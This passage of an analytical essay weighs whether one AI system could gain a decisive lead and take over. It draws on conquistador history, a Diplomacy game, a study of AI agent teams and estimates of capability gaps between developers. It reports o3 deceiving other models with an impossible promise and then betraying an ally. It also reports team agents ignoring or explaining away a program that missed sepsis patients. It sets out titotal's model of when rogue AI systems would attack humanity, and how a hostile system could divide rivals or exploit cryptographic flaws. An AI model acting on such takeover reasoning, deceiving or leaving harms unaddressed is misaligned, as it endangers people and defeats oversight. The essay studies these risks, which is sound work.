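All three had local help. Kokotajlo estimates that 98 percent of Cortés's army were native allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. After defeating the Aztecs, Cortés also used native armies against neighboring peoples. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and found allies on the losing side.

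The Tlaxcalans saw the Aztec Empire as a greater threat than a few hundred Spaniards. As balance-of-power theory predicts, they joined forces against the strongest state they knew, but this helped create a stronger one. An AI system could exploit the same mistake by offering to help the second- and third-placed companies or countries against the first.

Critics of the comparison point to disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, during the war, and may have helped start the Inca civil war by killing the previous emperor. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, so it can't be necessary for this kind of conquest. He expected it to have mattered in Peru mainly by reducing native troop numbers and causing the civil war. Both effects would have helped Pizarro a great deal, though. A rogue AI system could not count on an epidemic that spared its own side unless it made one.

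The Spaniards' advantage in weapons may also have been too large for their conquests to be good evidence about small leads. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armor had helped Cortés most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave this exact order only a 20 percent chance of being right. The Aztecs had none of these. Afonso is a better precedent for a small lead, because many of his opponents had guns. He also had more support from home than the other two, and he achieved less. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and Portugal never fully controlled Indian Ocean trade.

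All three men are also famous because they succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men and much the same equipment as Cortés. Only four are known to have survived. To estimate a small force's chances, we would have to count all such expeditions, including little-known ones.

Kokotajlo acknowledged in the post that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The cases show that a conqueror can win without being stronger than everyone else combined if the others are already divided, but not how often conquerors succeed this way.

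### Coalitions and teams of AI models

Diplomacy is a board game that depends on forming and breaking alliances. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 language models play it, seven at a time.

In one of these games, a coalition stopped the leader. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly organized the others against it. o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4, until then a loyal ally of Gemini, to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. After the coalition had held Gemini back, o3 eliminated Opus and won.

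One game isn't enough to estimate how often models would do this, but it shows how a coalition can replace one winner with another. The coalition's task was also easier because every player could see on the board who was ahead, whereas a leading AI system might be able to hide its strength.

Groups of AI agents can fail to deal with a danger even when they have no reason to compete. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching at least 95 percent of cases and also a cost target, but it was impossible to meet both. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

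With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But greater capability didn't always make teams worse. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

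Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents.

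| Change to the team | Average gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points |
| Written safety document | 15 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document together | 32 points |

A single agent caught 24 points more than the unchanged team on this measure. Naming a safety lead closed that gap on average, though it worked less well with some models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work.

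These agents mostly kept to the narrow tasks they had been given. They were not free riding in the economist's sense, because they were copies of one model working toward shared goals. Companies defending against a rogue AI system could fail in the same way if each told its system to protect only its own customers. Someone would have to be responsible for watching for threats to all of them. Rivals may find that hard to accept, because whoever has the authority to inspect and correct everyone's systems could misuse it, as o3 did with its coalition.

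### Would AI rivals fight each other or side with the leader?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* lists coalition-building among AI systems as one of the forces that could prevent any of them from becoming dominant. titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish with an extra queen, expects violent conflict if AI systems have unlimited and incompatible goals, because each would be a deadly threat to all the others as well as to humanity. Even a new version of the same system would be an enemy if its developer had changed its goals.

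A system in this position can't wait indefinitely for a good opportunity. titotal supposes that it has a chance P(t) of defeating humanity if it attacks at time t, and that it must then fight the other AI systems. If there are N(t) equally strong systems including itself, its overall chance is

P(t) / N(t)

Waiting helps a system only while its chance of defeating humanity grows faster than the number of systems. Suppose a system starts alone with a 1 percent chance. If that chance doubles every year while the number of systems grows by half, its overall chance (the first figure divided by the second) rises to 5.6 percent after six years, so it should wait. If the number of systems doubles every year while its chance of defeating humanity grows by half, its overall chance falls to 0.75 percent after one year, so it should attack at once. The systems that improve most slowly therefore have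 the most reason to attack early, and titotal expects many failed attacks that would warn people of the danger.

titotal also expects AI systems to report each other's plots to humans, and to join humans in stopping any system that gets close to victory. Alliances among the systems would be fragile. In titotal's example, two systems that keep their agreement score 50 each. If one betrays the other, the traitor scores 51 and the victim 10, and if both attack they score 20 each. The gain from betrayal is only one point, but both will attack unless something punishes them for it.

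Weaker AI systems might instead side with the leader, either because they expect it to win and want a share of the result, or because they prefer its goals to those of their human owners. This resembles the bargain Bayesian Investor described, except that the leader would get the largest share. A system whose developer plans to replace it might find even a small share attractive.

These predictions differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about the systems' goals. titotal's systems want everything, so they can never be safe from one another. A system that only wanted to keep running, or to finish its assigned work, would have little reason to start such a war, but it might accept a modest offer from the leader. If the weaker systems shared their owners' goals, they would resist the leader for the same reasons their owners would.

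The ability to make binding agreements matters just as much. The political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. They may fail to reach one, he argued, if they can't trust each other to keep it or if they misjudge each other's strength. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might overcome both problems and reach a bargain that excludes people. But the same ability would also let the weaker systems commit to a coalition against the leader, with penalties for free riding. Nobody knows which agreement they would choose. If the systems can't make binding agreements, they would have little reason to trust promises from either the leader or the coalition.

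Finally, a coalition needs time. The states that fought revolutionary France and then Napoleon had from 1792 to 1815 to learn from their defeats and form new alliances. titotal's warnings would come from failed attacks, but a quickly improving system would have good reason to wait until an attack was likely to succeed. If a leader could disable its rivals within days, a coalition would be useful only if its members had already agreed who would watch for an attack, who could order a response and what each member would have to do.

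## How large are the leads between AI systems now, and do they grow?

On public tests in late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level and Google is close behind. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores for October 23.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
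| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

A three-point gap on this index means little by itself, but we can use release dates to express it as a lead in time. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13. It has the same score as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around September 1, so Google was about six weeks behind. Google had not been this close to the top since February.

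Which AI system leads depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record score of 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. A conflict that depended mostly on writing software might therefore have a different leader from one that depended on math.

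Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on hard tasks. Epoch had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. At the basic difficulty, the best models won over 90 percent of their games. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent and GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent, while the other models tested won almost none.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Public scores leave out systems that developers have trained but not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says these systems are more powerful than anything the public can use. Wildeford adds that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That figure is a loose guess, but it suggests that a developer could have an advantage over its customers even with the same model.

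The best public sign of how unreleased models compare comes from cryptography. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and had always been there to find, so it is unlikely that either company's models were years ahead of the other's.

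A lead of some months is still possible. The companies are keeping their discovery dates and methods secret, and they did not say whether they found the same weaknesses.

Even a short lead could matter for discoveries of this kind, because repairs take time. The two companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their systems to newer cryptography and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. If a hostile system found such a weakness a month before anyone else, it could exploit the weakness for that month while nobody knew repairs were needed, and then keep exploiting it against everyone who had not finished them.

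### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on computers they control. Other developers publish theirs, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Defenders everywhere can use these open-weight models, but so can people who want to do harm, and nobody can take back a copy once someone has downloaded it.

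*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The lag partly depends on release schedules. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and its lag has grown by a day every day since.

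Other estimates differ. Mozilla puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Barry found that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more in a conflict than average ability does (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The top open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

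### How months become a margin

To turn a lead in time into a capability margin, we need to know how fast AI systems improve and how much each improvement helps. Suppose a leader is T years ahead, effective compute grows by g powers of ten a year, and each power of ten adds r Elo points. The leader's margin is then

r × g × T

Fogelson and colleagues' estimates for chips, methods and spending multiply to about elevenfold growth in effective compute a year. If we round that to tenfold, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, in effective compute. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, that lead is worth 125 Elo points, which gives the leader a 67 percent chance of winning a game that cannot end in a draw.

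If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, and the same three-month lead equals a factor of 3.2 in effective compute. The margin doubles to 250 points, and the chance of winning rises to 81 percent.

The Hex rate may not apply to language models, or to anything like a conflict. For Connect Four, the table uses the rate Neumann and Gros measured, 220 points per tenfold increase.

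| Lead in time | Hex rate, tenfold a year | Hex rate, hundredfold a year | Connect Four rate, tenfold a year | Connect Four rate, hundredfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| 3 months | 67% | 81% | 58% | 65% |
| 6 months | 81% | 95% | 65% | 78% |
| 12 months | 95% | 99.7% | 78% | 93% |

In October, Google was six weeks behind the leader. A lead of that size would give the leader a 59 percent chance of winning at the Hex rate and the slower pace. The leader would need a lead of nearly ten months at the slower pace, or five at the faster one, to have an even chance against ten rivals who fully pooled their strengths.

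### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo has argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improves gradually, though people who expect gradual improvement often conclude otherwise. A fixed lead in time is worth more when progress is fast, so a project that was always three months ahead would only need the whole field to speed up until three months of progress was enough to overpower everyone else. If effective compute grew ten-thousandfold a year, for example, a three-month lead would be a tenfold advantage in effective compute.

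The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the lead stays at three months. Several things tend to shorten it, including theft. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if an American company soon trains an AI system that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief who got the weights would catch up immediately, but would be three months behind again three months later unless it also used the stolen system to speed up its own research.

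Rivals can also learn from the leader without stealing anything. Once they know something is possible, they can skip many of the leader's failed approaches, and they can train their own models on a released model's answers. Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Several developers also buy chips from the same few manufacturers, so a better chip seldom helps only one of them for long.

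These forces have not closed the gap so far. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and the major open-weight releases of 2026 were between 64 and 175 days behind. The lag shows no clear trend. If progress has sped up since 2024, the same lag now means a larger difference in capability, as Kokotajlo's argument implies.

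Kapoor and colleagues expect organizations to change slowly. That slowness might also give rivals time to catch up, though not in a fast cyberattack.

### How fast is Anthropic improving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that progress has sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

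Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI help with research causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

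Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. When Epoch gave models realistic tasks from its own work, they did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If research comes to depend mostly on experiment design and interpretation, the acceleration might slow.

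Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Capabilities come from training compute and better methods. If the two had contributed equally in the past and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, allows for a range of two to three times.

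Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Improving methods two to three times faster therefore requires four to nine times faster labor. Easy improvements also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra estimates that labor must speed up ten times, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

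Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If Cotra is right, a rival without comparable AI systems couldn't keep up by hiring either.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, METR's estimate led Lifland and colleagues, who run the project, to shorten their forecasts sharply. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top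 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The August version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they now infer, so they had underestimated either the pace of progress or their own uncertainty. The new forecasts also depend heavily on one estimate for one company.

### Are rivals speeding up too?

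The effect of acceleration on a lead depends on when the rivals accelerate. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its pace doubles, from growing its effective compute tenfold each year to growing it a hundredfold each year. In the table, the rival's lag is the time since the leader was at the rival's current level.

| When the rival's pace doubles | Leader's advantage in effective compute after a year | Rival's lag after a year | Leader's chance of winning, Hex rate |
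|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 1.8 times | 6 weeks | 67% |
| Three months later | 3.2 times | 3 months | 81% |
| Never | 18 times | 7.5 months | 97% |

If something doubles every developer's speed at once, such as a new chip that all of them can buy, the rival's lag halves and the leader's chance of winning doesn't change. Kokotajlo's argument applies when each developer speeds up only once its own AI systems are good enough to help. The main danger is that the rival never speeds up, because the lead then keeps growing.

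METR's data don't show which case applies. When METR included models from every developer, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The other developers may be speeding up less, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, so the comparison may make the others look better than they are.

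Public scores suggest Anthropic's rivals have kept up. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would have gained a tenfold lead over OpenAI in effective compute, but the two companies were tied in October. OpenAI may also have sped up, or it may have started the year ahead. Kimi's developer must also have improved at about the same pace as the leaders, since its last two major models were 95 and 64 days behind at release.

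Counting unreleased models could change this picture. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. There is no equivalent public assessment of OpenAI or Google, so we can't tell whether their internal models have kept up.

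### What would widen or narrow the gaps

Compute will probably matter more as AI systems do more of the research. In Cotra's model, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up the discovery of better methods by only about 40 percent if people do the research, because the amount of labor stays the same. If AI systems do it, twice the compute can also provide twice the labor, and the pace doubles. A developer with a larger share of the world's compute could then pull steadily ahead of rivals with equally good ideas. The gap would narrow if chip makers sold to every developer and widen if one company outbid the others for most of the supply.

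Secrecy protects a lead from imitation. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the company evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. Secrecy also makes a lead harder to see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) judged that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low-risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that judgment almost four months after mid-July. At the doubled pace, effective compute grows more than fourfold in that time.

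A long delay between internal use and release puts everyone else further behind. Suppose a developer uses a model privately for three months, and its public models are three months ahead of the best open-weight one. A hospital that relies on the open-weight model is then six months behind the developer's internal system. At the Hex rate and the doubled pace, that gap gives the leader a 95 percent chance of winning. Faster public release would help the hospital, but it would also help attackers. Developers can instead give selected defenders early access. Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon thirteen days before its public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before announcing them.
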